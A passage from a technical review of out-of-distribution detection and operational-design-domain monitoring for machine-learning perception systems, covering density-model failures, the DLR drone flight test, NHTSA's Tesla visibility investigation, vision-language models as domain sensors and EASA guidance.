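Foreign values with mean 0 and variance *v* have an average log density of −½ log 2π − *v*/2. If *v* is 0.25, this is 0.375 higher than the average for the training values, because the foreign values lie closer to the peak. With 3,072 independent values in each image, the total difference is 1,152 per image.

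Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation of this kind for a restricted version of Glow. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so the approximation predicts that the model will give them a higher density whatever parameters it has learned. It also predicts that making images greyer will raise their density, and the experiments confirmed this.

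In high dimensions, there may be almost no training data where the density is highest. In the example, the density peaks at the centre, but a typical image lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed raising an alarm when the density is too far above or below its usual value for training data. This caught the foreign images in several of the earlier failures.

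What counts as typical depends on what the detector measures. Li and colleagues point out that an image at the centre is extremely unusual in its distance from the centre, but the average of its coordinates is ordinary because that average is close to zero for typical images too.

### Would a perfect density model solve the problem?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to inaccurate models. They argue that someone could draw images from the CIFAR-10 distribution forever without getting a house number. The true probability of a house number would then be zero, and a perfect model would completely separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. They also show that a model can generate good images and still make errors large enough to make detection fail.

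Le Lan and Dinh (2020) disagree in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, because density depends on how the data are encoded. Suppose a pixel's brightness *x* lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2*x*. The density is 1.8 at a brightness of 0.9 and 0.2 at a brightness of 0.1, so the dark pixel looks more unusual. Now suppose the camera stores *z* = *x*³ instead. This loses no information, but it squeezes dark values together and spreads bright ones apart, changing the density to 2/(3*x*). The bright pixel now has a density of 0.74 and the dark one 6.7, so the bright pixel looks more unusual.

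Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable re-encoding can give every input the same density, or put the inputs in almost any order of density. In one of their examples, nearly all pixels are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels have about the same density as the black ones because they occupy a much smaller range of colours. A density detector would not flag them, though a person would notice them immediately.

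Zhang and colleagues assume that the familiar distribution never produces a foreign image. Le Lan and Dinh instead assume that every image has positive density, and they note that even slight random noise in the pixels would make the distributions overlap. Their proof does not apply directly to digital images, which have a finite number of possible pixel values, but they expect similar problems there.

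The assumption of no overlap is plausible for house numbers and animals. It fails for many departures from an operational design domain, since the same runway image can come from either side of a distance limit. In those cases, even a perfect model of the training distribution would not guarantee good detection.

According to both papers, a detector needs some assumption about what foreign data look like. Zhang and colleagues prove that no detector that scores one image at a time can beat random guessing against every possible foreign distribution. Because many images receive the same score, a foreign distribution could contain only some of the images at each score and still produce every score as often as the original distribution does. The detector's scores could not then be used to tell the two distributions apart.

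Bayes' rule shows what is missing from a density score:

odds that *x* is foreign = [*p*(*x* | foreign) / *p*(*x* | familiar)] × prior odds

A density model estimates only *p*(*x* | familiar). The ratio in brackets does not change when someone re-encodes the data, but calculating it also requires a model of the foreign images.

A density model that fits the familiar data less accurately can be better at detecting foreign data. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values are normally distributed with mean 0 and foreign values with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring values by their density under a perfect model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because values equally far above and below 0 get the same score. A badly wrong model with its mean far below 0 gives larger values higher novelty scores across the range of the data, and its AUROC approaches 0.92. Li and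 colleagues found a similar effect with ResNet-50 features from ImageNet, where making the density model less accurate steadily improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD.

Some repairs rely on an implicit assumption about foreign data. One compares the density the model assigns to an image with how well a general-purpose compressor handles that image, so that simple images no longer score well just for being simple. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) tested this correction on a model trained on pictures of clothing, along with its own method, which changes how the model trains on fine image detail. The figures are AUROCs.

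| Foreign images | Density alone | With complexity correction | Frequency-regularised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.165 | 0.932 | 0.909 |
| Handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 0.630 | 0.629 | 0.887 |
| Photographs of scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.508 | 1.000 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.490 | 1.000 |

The correction fixed detection of the digits but reduced detection of scenes and noise to chance. The frequency-regularised model did well on all four, but this does not show that it would do well on others.

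### Larger models and training on foreign examples

Larger networks generally make better novelty detectors. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to detect out-of-distribution images better. However, some of the models that did best on ImageNet-OOD had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken, so they had already seen the supposedly new classes.

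The problem remained even with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data and the largest of 12 networks in a separate comparison. The linear classifier with true labels still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical detector did worse.

Another remedy, *outlier exposure*, adds foreign images to the training set and trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on them. Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It improved detection of most datasets containing new kinds of object, but not of handwritten digits, which looked very different from the foreign images used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images, such as noisy or blurred ones. In a landing system, outlier exposure could therefore improve the novelty alarm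 but reduce the model scope.

A classifier can instead have an extra "none of these" class. Li and colleagues trained one on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

### How defenders can respond

The best reply to these criticisms is that every detector must fail on some foreign data, as Zhang and colleagues proved, so a dataset on which feature or confidence scores fail does not show that the scores are useless. A fairer test would use the foreign data a system is likely to receive. An imperfect score can still be useful if it rises when a lens gets dirty or a sensor breaks.

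Some practical evidence supports this view. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* describes feature-based detectors as accurate and efficient at catching model failures, though hard to interpret. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* (2024) notes that familiar and foreign images can have indistinguishable features, but reports that training on real or synthetic foreign examples can reduce the problem. Li and colleagues themselves accept that extensive pre-training usually helps, and found that combining feature and confidence scores improved detection of Textures for many models.

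This reply works best when engineers can list the faults and changes they expect and test the detector on each. It gives less support to using novelty detectors to protect against those that nobody has anticipated.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved away from relying on a single density value. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses several statistics from the successive steps of a diffusion model to detect a change and identify its type. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *DUO* (2026) also build detectors on diffusion models.

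*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes most earlier repairs for still reducing a model's output to one or a few numbers. It uses a probabilistic circuit, a model made of many small probability calculations, and keeps the result of each calculation. However, the method evaluates inputs in batches, and a monitor on a landing aircraft may have to evaluate each frame as it arrives. Researchers are also still working on the original density problem. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) addresses it in models of the same type as Glow.

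Vision-language models allow a different kind of score. A model such as CLIP learns from captioned images to give matching images and text similar internal representations. A detector can compare a new image with written descriptions of the expected objects and raise an alarm if none fits well. It can also compare the image with descriptions of unwanted objects, which supplies some of the information about foreign data that a density model lacks. The score measures how well the image fits these descriptions, so it depends on which descriptions someone chose and on what CLIP learned from its captions.

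Li and colleagues tested CLIP in a more conventional way. They built an ImageNet classifier on it and scored each image by the classifier's top probability. The table shows the share of foreign images that three of their classifiers missed at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Model | Missed in ImageNet-OOD | Missed in Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 77% | 66% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, pre-trained on images and captions | 69% | 54% |
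| DINOv2 ViT-G/14, pre-trained on images alone | 56% | 48% |

CLIP did better than ResNet-50 but worse than DINOv2, a larger network trained without captions. CLIP's advantage over ResNet-50 may therefore come from its size and broader training data rather than from language.

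## How does a monitor check that a system is inside its domain?

A domain monitor compares measurements of the current situation with written limits. For each condition in the domain, an engineer chooses a quantity that a program can read, a source for it and a limit. The table shows possible choices for the runway detector's four conditions.

| Condition | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The runway has distinctive markings | The runway's record lists them | Airport database |
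| The aircraft is in the landing cone of exactly one runway | Distance, angles and attitude are within range for one runway only | Satellite position, attitude sensors, runway coordinates |
| The runway is fully visible | All four corners fall inside the frame | The same, plus the camera's field of view |
| Clear daylight, no adverse weather | The sun is high enough, and the report gives good visibility and no rain or snow | Clock, position, airport weather report |

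These tests do not use the camera image, so the limit on monitors that use only the model's input does not apply to them. Dario and colleagues note that in practice "ODD monitoring" can also mean checking the range and distribution of the input data, which is closer to novelty detection.

Some tests check a proxy for the condition instead of the condition itself. Geometry can show that the runway lies within the frame, but a low cloud might still hide it. Torens and Gupta's *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* gives the example of restricting an AI component to daytime by allowing it to run only between 10 am and 2 pm. A clock is cheap and reliable, but it can't detect a thunderstorm that darkens the sky at noon.

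Other conditions are best checked with a clock. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a robot that can navigate a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours under hospital policy. A monitor can check this with a clock and a timetable, but not with a camera image.

### From written limits to a running program

*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents software that converts a written domain into monitoring rules. Its example is a drone whose person detector has a permitted altitude of 20 to 50 metres, with warnings at 25 and 45. The software turns each number into a rule in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of sensor data.

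A person still had to match each condition to a field in the drone's flight log. The domain specifies altitude in metres above the ground, but the log recorded it in millimetres above sea level. The limits in the finished rules are 200 and 230 metres, which implies the ground was 180 metres above sea level.

Mistakes in this step can be hard to notice. If nobody converts the units, a drone 210 metres above sea level produces a reading of 210,000. The rule "alarm above 230" then raises an alarm all the time, so someone will investigate, but the rule "alarm below 200" never raises one, even when the drone is far too low.

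A fixed offset also works only over flat ground. For the flight test described below, Torens and colleagues used a terrain map instead. Their monitor takes the drone's height from satellite positioning and subtracts the elevation of the ground beneath it.

Torens, Gupta and colleagues checked their rules against logs from real drone flights and from simulated flights of a Boeing 737, in which they changed the autopilot's targets to push the aircraft outside its limits. This tests whether the rules catch violations in the logged values, but not whether those values are right.

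The monitor treats the system as inside its domain only if every test passes. A test can also return "unknown" if a sensor fails or no suitable sensor exists. The safe choice is to treat "unknown" as a failure because, as Torens, Gupta and colleagues point out, the learned component cannot be used safely if nobody can establish whether it is in its domain. Since every test must pass, each added test can cause more false alarms.

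In addition to a limit, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying how often the signal updates, what the system must do when a condition fails, how quickly it must do it, and who has the authority to resolve the event. It lists stale information among the ways a monitor can fail. If the altitude signal freezes at 40 metres, the altitude test will keep passing while the drone climbs to 80, so the monitor should also check the age of each reading.

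### Setting a margin

Measurements contain errors, so a monitor that waits for the reading to reach the limit may act too late. Suppose the altitude limit is 50 metres and the reading *r* differs from the true altitude *h* by at most 2 metres. Then

*h* ≤ *r* + 2.

A reading *r* guarantees that *h* is at most 50 only if *r* is at most 48, so the monitor must act when *r* rises to 48 metres. It must also act when *r* falls to 22 metres, because the lower limit is 20. The range of acceptable readings shrinks from 30 metres to 26.

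The margin prevents misses but causes false alarms. A drone at a true altitude of 47 metres is inside its domain, but its reading could be 49, which would trigger an alarm.

The drone also keeps moving while the system responds. If it is climbing at 3 metres per second and takes one second to stop climbing, it could rise another 3 metres, so the monitor would have to act at 45 metres.

Horizontal limits need similar allowances. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from Germany's civil aviation authority, adds allowances for position error, reaction time and the stopping manoeuvre. A drone travelling at speed *v* that reacts after time *t* and brakes by tilting at an angle *φ* needs a distance of

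*vt* + *v*² / (2*g* tan *φ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 10 metres per second, with a one-second reaction and a 30-degree tilt, this comes to 10 + 8.8 = 18.8 metres, before any allowance for position error.

The 2-metre bound is an assumption, and satellite positioning can occasionally be off by much more. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a drone at exactly 50 metres has a 2.3% chance of giving a reading below 48. A 3-metre margin reduces this to about 0.1%. Taking more readings helps little if they share the same error, for example because the terrain map is wrong.

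*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes handling uncertainty about the domain before the final decision. The system estimates the probability that it is outside its domain and uses this estimate to choose its margins. But the final check is a fixed rule that always gives the same answer for the same values, because random verdicts would complicate an audit after an accident.

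### The DLR drone test

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a domain monitor in flight in October 2022. In their scenario, an air taxi must not land if people are on the landing pad. A six-rotor drone represented the taxi, and mannequins on an airfield at Cochstedt represented the people. The drone carried a downward-facing camera and YOLOv7-tiny, a small object-detection network trained on aerial photographs of people and on images from the team's earlier flights.

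The team set the detector's domain using the available training data and engineering judgement:

- altitude from 20 to 50 metres
- speed from 0 to 10 metres per second
- camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical
- position inside one of four overlapping areas of the airfield, depending on the phase of the mission

The aircraft as a whole had wider limits, including altitudes up to 100 metres and speeds up to 15 metres per second. It was also restricted to daylight and good weather, but the domain monitor did not check for either.

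The drone made twelve flights along the same waypoints.

| Flight | Altitude | Speed | Camera | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | None |
| 3 | 20 m, with one leg at 30 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | None |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | Speed |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Altitude |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Altitude |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45° | Camera angle |
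| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | Altitude and speed |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical, with tape over the lens | None |

The camera recorded 6,993 images. Torens and colleagues chose 587 at random and labelled the 684 mannequins in them by hand. They counted a detector's box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.5. *Precision* is the share of the detector's boxes that were correct, and *recall* is the share of mannequins the detector found.

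| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the domain | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Over all flights, the detector therefore found about 350 mannequins and drew about 120 false boxes. Torens and colleagues did not publish the number of mannequins in the in-domain images, but if it was half the total, recall outside the domain would have been about 0.15. Even inside the domain, the detector missed about one mannequin in eight. A hovering drone would get several chances to find a person, but a detector that misses someone in one frame is likely to miss them in the next.

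The size of the improvement depends on the flights the team chose. They deliberately varied the conditions, and some flights were far outside the limits, such as the one at 80 metres and the two with the camera tilted 45 degrees. The difference would probably be much smaller for a drone that only occasionally drifted up to 52 metres. The overall figures of 0.74 and 0.51 describe this mix of flights and would not apply to normal operation.

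The labelled set is also small, averaging about 49 images per flight, and images from the same flight resemble each other. Only six flights stayed within the altitude, speed and angle limits. Of those six, one had no mannequins, one ended after two minutes because of power problems, and one had tape over the lens. All twelve flights took place at one airfield in one week.

Because the team based the limits partly on the training data, many out-of-domain images were probably also novel. The detector did worse outside the limits, but the test cannot separate the effect of leaving the domain from the effect of novel images.

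The test also does not measure the monitor's own false alarms and misses, which would require an independent record of the drone's true altitude, speed and angle. Flight 3 would have been useful for this, because most of it was at exactly the lower altitude limit, where a small error could change the monitor's verdict. The monitor marked the detector's output as trustworthy or not for an operator watching on the ground. It was not connected to the autopilot and did not run on hardware independent of the detector.

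### The taped lens

For the twelfth flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. The tape changed the image but not the drone's position or movement. The planned altitude, speed and camera angle were all within the limits, so those checks would pass.

Only one of the four image statistics in the team's novelty detector, the edge statistic, separated the two sets of images. It was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 on the comparison flights, so any cutoff between those values would have classified every image correctly.

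This is good evidence that a domain monitor without an image check can miss a camera fault, but weaker evidence that the edge statistic would catch such faults in general. Three layers of tape are a severe fault, and the gap might disappear with a thin film of dirt. A sharp image of snow or calm water might also contain few edges. Torens and colleagues did not report precision or recall for the taped flight alone, so it is unclear how much the tape harmed detection.

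An engineer could add "the lens is clean" to the domain's conditions and test for it with the edge statistic. The same calculation would then be a domain test, with a limit chosen to detect blur rather than to mark the boundary of the training data.

### Conditions that software has to recognise

A sensor can measure altitude directly, but many domains include conditions that are harder to measure, such as "no fog" or "paved road". Torens, Gupta and colleagues point out that "cobblestone" is easy to write into a domain, but it is hard to find a sensor that distinguishes it from concrete. They mention one partial solution, defining light rain by droplet size and rainfall rate, but the vehicle then needs a source for both quantities.

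A monitor can use outside information, such as the road type from a map and the forecast from a weather service. But Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026) explain in *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition* that weather services are often too coarse to capture a local fog bank, a brief plume of dust, or snow left on the road after the snowfall has ended. A camera on the vehicle records the current conditions at its location.

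Engineers usually train a classifier to detect fog in an image. The domain monitor then contains a learned component with its own training distribution and model scope, so it can fail on novel inputs, just like the model it is meant to protect.

Suppose a fog classifier misses the fog in 5% of foggy scenes that resemble its training images and in 60% of those that do not, such as fog lit by coloured signs at night. If one foggy scene in five is unfamiliar, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%, and unfamiliar scenes account for three-quarters of the misses. If the test set contained only familiar fog, the measured miss rate would be about 5%.

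Maghsoumi and colleagues studied a shift of this kind by training classifiers to recognise clear weather, rain, snow, fog and sand on 9,105 images that were not street views, then testing them on 1,886 street scenes. The weather categories were the same, but the viewpoint, optics and composition differed. Classifiers trained only on the first set did significantly worse on street scenes than those also adapted to unlabelled street images. The benefit of adapting may be somewhat overstated, because the team used accuracy on the labelled street scenes to decide when to stop training.

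Many recognisers also have to choose from a fixed list of labels. The driving system in *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and produces text, to describe the road from a camera image. The model must label the surface as dry, wet or snowy, and the weather as clear, heavy rain or dense fog. The labels come from the conditions available in the simulator used for training and testing, except for snow, which the developers added.

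Black ice is not on the list, so the model would have to give it one of the three surface labels. If the label were "dry", the system would greatly overestimate the road's grip and allow too short a following distance. The model also updates its description only every two seconds, and a car at 90 kilometres per hour travels 50 metres in that time.

### A camera-based check on the road

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system for cars on public roads, includes a similar recogniser. The system relies entirely on cameras to detect the road ahead, and its software is supposed to recognise when poor visibility has degraded their performance and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an investigation by the US regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal.

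In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla later began developing an update that, by its own analysis, might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also found further crashes in similar conditions in which the software gave no warning or warned too late. In each of these, the driving system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. One would expect this pattern when a monitor and the model it protects depend on the same cameras, since glare can impair both at once.

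NHTSA does not call the software a domain monitor or attribute the failures to novel images. Glare and fog are ordinary driving conditions, so the training data may well have included them. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, how long it takes to recognise a condition after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. A recogniser that is always right but needs three seconds would be too slow for a car two seconds from a collision.

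### Vision-language models as domain sensors

Training a separate classifier for every condition in a large domain would take a lot of work. A vision-language model might avoid this, because an engineer can describe a new condition in words without giving the model any examples, which is called *zero-shot* use. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models could recognise the conditions that make up a driving domain.

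The ODD-TAX-232 dataset has ten images for each of 232 concepts. It covers 96 scenery features, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 weather conditions and 42 "trigger conditions", such as a sign that is hard to read. Most images show daytime scenes, and the signs and infrastructure come from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each image has one label, for its main concept, which makes it possible to measure recall but not false alarms.

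Ünal and colleagues compared nine ways of prompting GPT-4o and found that the instructions made a large difference. A plain list of all 232 concepts gave a recall of 0.40. Splitting the task among five "experts", each with its own part of the list, raised recall to 0.59. Adding definitions and step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.73, but used more than 24,000 tokens (pieces of text) per image and required sending the image five times.

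Two attempts to guide the model in stages did worse than the plain list. Asking it to review its first answer gave 0.36, and asking it to identify the type of road first gave 0.22. Ünal and colleagues attribute this to errors in the first stage carrying over into the next. If the model mistakes a motorway for a rural road, it then looks for the wrong features.

They used the best instructions to compare four models. The table shows recall.

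| Concepts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 232 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Markings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Scenery | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Signs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Trigger conditions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Maverick was less reliable on rare markings and small areas of damage, while Molmo did poorly on lane counts, damage and bad weather. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, the weather scores come from only 120 images, so Maverick's lead over GPT-4o there is about six images. The team also chose the instructions by their score on the same dataset, which may have inflated GPT-4o's results, although Gemini did just as well with instructions written for another model.

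The second test used Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs with the position of each object marked. The models had to name and locate the objects.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.46 | 0.94 |

Recall on Mapillary was much higher than on ODD-TAX-232. Ünal and colleagues explain that Mapillary has fewer and broader categories, such as roads and buildings, which are common in the models' training data, while the finer concepts in their own dataset are rarer there. "Zero-shot" means that the model was not trained for this particular task, but its performance still depends on its training data. A high score on common objects is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would recognise an unusual condition at the edge of a domain.

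Precision matters too, because a false detection can make a car stop or hand over control for no reason, which is dangerous in dense traffic. Gemini found the most objects on Mapillary, but 29% of its detections were wrong.

Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model to be used alone as an on-board domain sensor. All four models date from 2024 or 2025. Current ones would probably do better, but the study does not show by how much.

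They consider the models more useful before a journey, when people can correct mistakes. A model could use photographs to list the features along a route, and a reviewer could check the list before it goes into a map. The monitor on the vehicle could then look up the type of road using only its position and the map, but it would still have to recognise fog during the journey.

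## Why are novelty detectors used as domain monitors, and when would that be justified?

Some researchers use a novelty detector to decide whether a vehicle has left its operational design domain, because they treat leaving the domain as equivalent to encountering novel inputs. For example, *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (Sämann and Gross, 2023) uses "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably and defines the domain by the distribution of the training data.

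They trained a network to label every pixel of a road scene, using 2,392 computer-generated images, all set at dawn. They then added a second output that redraws the image, and used the quality of the redrawing as a novelty score. For testing, they counted 1,775 other dawn images as in-domain and 13,921 images of spring, summer, winter, sunset, night, fog and rain as out-of-domain.

Few carmakers would exclude summer from a car's specified domain. A car approved for ordinary daylight would be inside its domain in many of those 13,921 images, so a domain alarm on them would be false. Sämann and Gross had no written specification, so their convention does no harm within the experiment. But they also suggest that certification could require detecting an exit from the domain. A certifying authority would want to know when the car leaves its approved conditions, and the experiment did not test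 detection of such exits.

### The York review

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, an October 2025 review by Victoria Hodge, Colin Paterson and Ibrahim Habli, makes the distinction more carefully. It draws the domain as one area within everything the system could encounter, and separately marks the region that is in-distribution for the model. Part of the domain lies outside that region because the training data are incomplete or wrong. The region also contains gaps where the model failed to learn.

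They illustrate the areas with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. The Chinese sign mentioned earlier is outside the domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it. Another sign falls into a gap because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and the resulting model never learned that sign.

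Hodge, Paterson and Habli call all three cases out of distribution, the Chinese sign with respect to the domain and the other two with respect to the model. They then rely on out-of-distribution detection to recognise when the system leaves its domain. They also say that only an analysis of the data can identify samples and trends that indicate such an exit. They overlook the clocks, maps and position fixes that a domain monitor can use.

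They deliberately adopt a broad "generalized OOD" definition that includes outlier, anomaly and novelty detection, and their survey covers some rule-based checks. Under this definition, a program that compares altitude with a limit might count as out-of-distribution detection, so such detection could do the job they give it almost by definition. They also say that monitoring should cover contextual data as well as sensor data, and that out-of-distribution detection is only one part of monitoring.

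Readers may misapply the claim to the detectors that usually go by that name. Most of the methods that the York review lists for detecting "novel scenarios and ODD shifts" use uncertainty estimates, generative models or foundation models (large general-purpose networks). These methods do not compare a measured condition with a written limit of the domain.

The review also mentions a case where the substitution clearly fails. A car at level 5, the highest level of driving automation, has the whole world as its domain. It can never leave that domain, but it will still encounter things missing from its training data. If its engineers used a novelty detector as a domain monitor, every alarm would be false.

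### Why the substitution is attractive

The two ideas are easy to confuse because their names are similar. Hodge, Paterson and Habli write "ODD" at least twice where they mean "OOD". In machine learning, "domain" can also mean a source of data, as in "domain adaptation", which adjusts a model trained on one source so that it works on another. Dario and colleagues say that the research fields developed largely in isolation, with safety engineers working on system-level monitors and machine-learning researchers on novelty detectors.

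Good data collection also makes the two properties coincide more often. Under EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the 2024 concept paper discussed earlier, applicants should collect data according to the defined domain. If they succeed, most in-domain inputs will be familiar, so a novelty detector will often agree with a domain monitor.

Many benchmarks hide the remaining difference between novelty detection and domain monitoring because their "novel" images come from another dataset. For example, the house numbers used to test detectors fitted to CIFAR-10 are unlike the training images and outside any sensible domain for a classifier of animals and vehicles. If a test has no images that are novel but in-domain, or familiar but out-of-domain, a detector gets the same score whether it is judged as a novelty detector or as a domain monitor.

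Suppose a detector flags 950 of 1,000 foreign images, so its miss rate is 5% both as a novelty detector and as a domain monitor. The tester then adds 1,000 images of streets just beyond a service boundary that isn't visible in the images. The detector flags 50 of them, the same share as for other familiar streets. It has now missed 1,000 of the 2,000 out-of-domain images, so its miss rate as a domain monitor is 50%. Its miss rate as a novelty detector is still 5% because the added images are not novel.

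Novelty detectors are also easy to build. A domain monitor needs a limit and a source of information for every condition, while a novelty detector needs only training images, which the engineers already have. Some detectors also reuse values that the model computes anyway. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. A detector that needs no list of conditions is therefore especially appealing.

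### What EASA asks for

Objective DA-02 in EASA's guidance, which sets out what an applicant should specify for the learned component, includes domain monitoring and detection of out-of-distribution input as separate operational requirements. An applicant who offered only a novelty detector would still have to explain how the system monitors its domain. Torens and Gupta (2025) also list the two separately, as supervision of environmental conditions and a check against the training distribution.

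The wording elsewhere is less clear. EASA defines the domain by the "range and distribution" of its operating parameters, and objective EXP-05 calls for monitoring whether inputs stay within both. A reader could take this as a request for a novelty detector.

However, these are distributions of parameters such as visibility, whereas a novelty detector for a camera works with the distribution of images. Checking a distribution also takes more than one observation. Suppose a domain permits visibility from 5 to 20 kilometres and specifies that 10% of approaches take place in visibility below 8 kilometres. A single approach at 6 kilometres is within the range and gives almost no information about the distribution. If 12 of 20 approaches took place below 8 kilometres, every one would still be in range, but the chance of so many under the specified distribution would be less than one in ten million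 if the approaches were independent.

An operator can find such a change by analysing records from many flights. EASA gives a similar example in its guidance on recording data, where the applicant checks whether the distribution of inputs has drifted from the original assumptions about the domain. Finding such a change may be a reason to collect more data and retrain the network, but it does not mean that any particular flight was out-of-domain.

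The two checks can overlap when the domain includes properties of the image, as in the taped-lens example. EASA allows applicants to add image parameters such as brightness, contrast and blur.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) reports on a project that EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight-control software, carried out in 2020 and 2021. It includes both a check of explicit operating parameters and a learned "distribution discriminator" under out-of-distribution detection. It describes the explicit parameters as easier to interpret, but the discriminator as more powerful and less subject to human bias.

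Guarantees about a model's performance on new data assume that the development data and the operating data come from the same "operational space", with the same probabilities. If engineers have identified that space correctly, novelty detectors and domain monitors both test this assumption, which is a reason to combine them.

Cima and colleagues also warn that passing such a test does not prove the assumption. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, so a detector usually has to reduce it to a summary. If the summaries have the wrong distribution, the images do too, but images with the wrong distribution can still produce ordinary summaries.

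### Four conditions for a valid substitution

Let *h*(*D*) be the set of inputs that in-domain situations can produce, and let *F* be the set of familiar inputs, those that the training data represent. A novelty detector would work perfectly as a domain monitor if four conditions held:

1. The training inputs cover everything the domain can produce, so *h*(*D*) lies inside *F*.
2. No training inputs come from outside the domain, so *F* lies inside *h*(*D*).
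3. Out-of-domain situations never produce an input in *h*(*D*).
4. The detector is accurate at the boundary, raising an alarm on every input outside *F* and on no input inside it.

If the training data cover the domain, every in-domain situation produces a familiar input, so an accurate novelty detector raises no alarm. It raises an alarm in every out-of-domain situation if those situations produce inputs that differ from in-domain inputs and are absent from the training data.

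Gaps in the training data cause false alarms. Misses occur when the training data include out-of-domain examples, or when out-of-domain situations look like in-domain ones. An inaccurate detector can cause both false alarms and misses.

A good novelty detector can still be a poor domain monitor. Suppose it flags 90% of novel inputs and only 1% of familiar ones. If 4% of in-domain inputs are novel, its false-alarm rate as a domain monitor is

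0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 1% = 4.6%.

If 30% of out-of-domain inputs are familiar, its miss rate is

0.30 × 99% + 0.70 × 10% = 36.7%.

A fixed factory camera can come close to meeting all four conditions, while a road vehicle will probably meet none of them. For example, a network might use a camera above a conveyor belt in a windowless hall to check that bottles have their caps on. Its domain is one type of bottle, standing upright, under normal lighting, with the camera in its original position.

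### Does the training data cover the domain?

A few weeks of recordings could cover nearly everything the factory camera will see. Something unusual, such as a worker's glove, might still appear in the picture. The domain permits this, so an alarm would be false, but someone could simply inspect the bottle by hand.

Covering a domain is much harder for vehicles. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* that EASA's guidelines require applicants to demonstrate complete coverage, meaning that the domain has no critical gaps. A road domain described by ten parameters, each divided into five bands, has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Even one image of each combination would miss things the parameters leave out, such as unusual pictures on the sides of buses.

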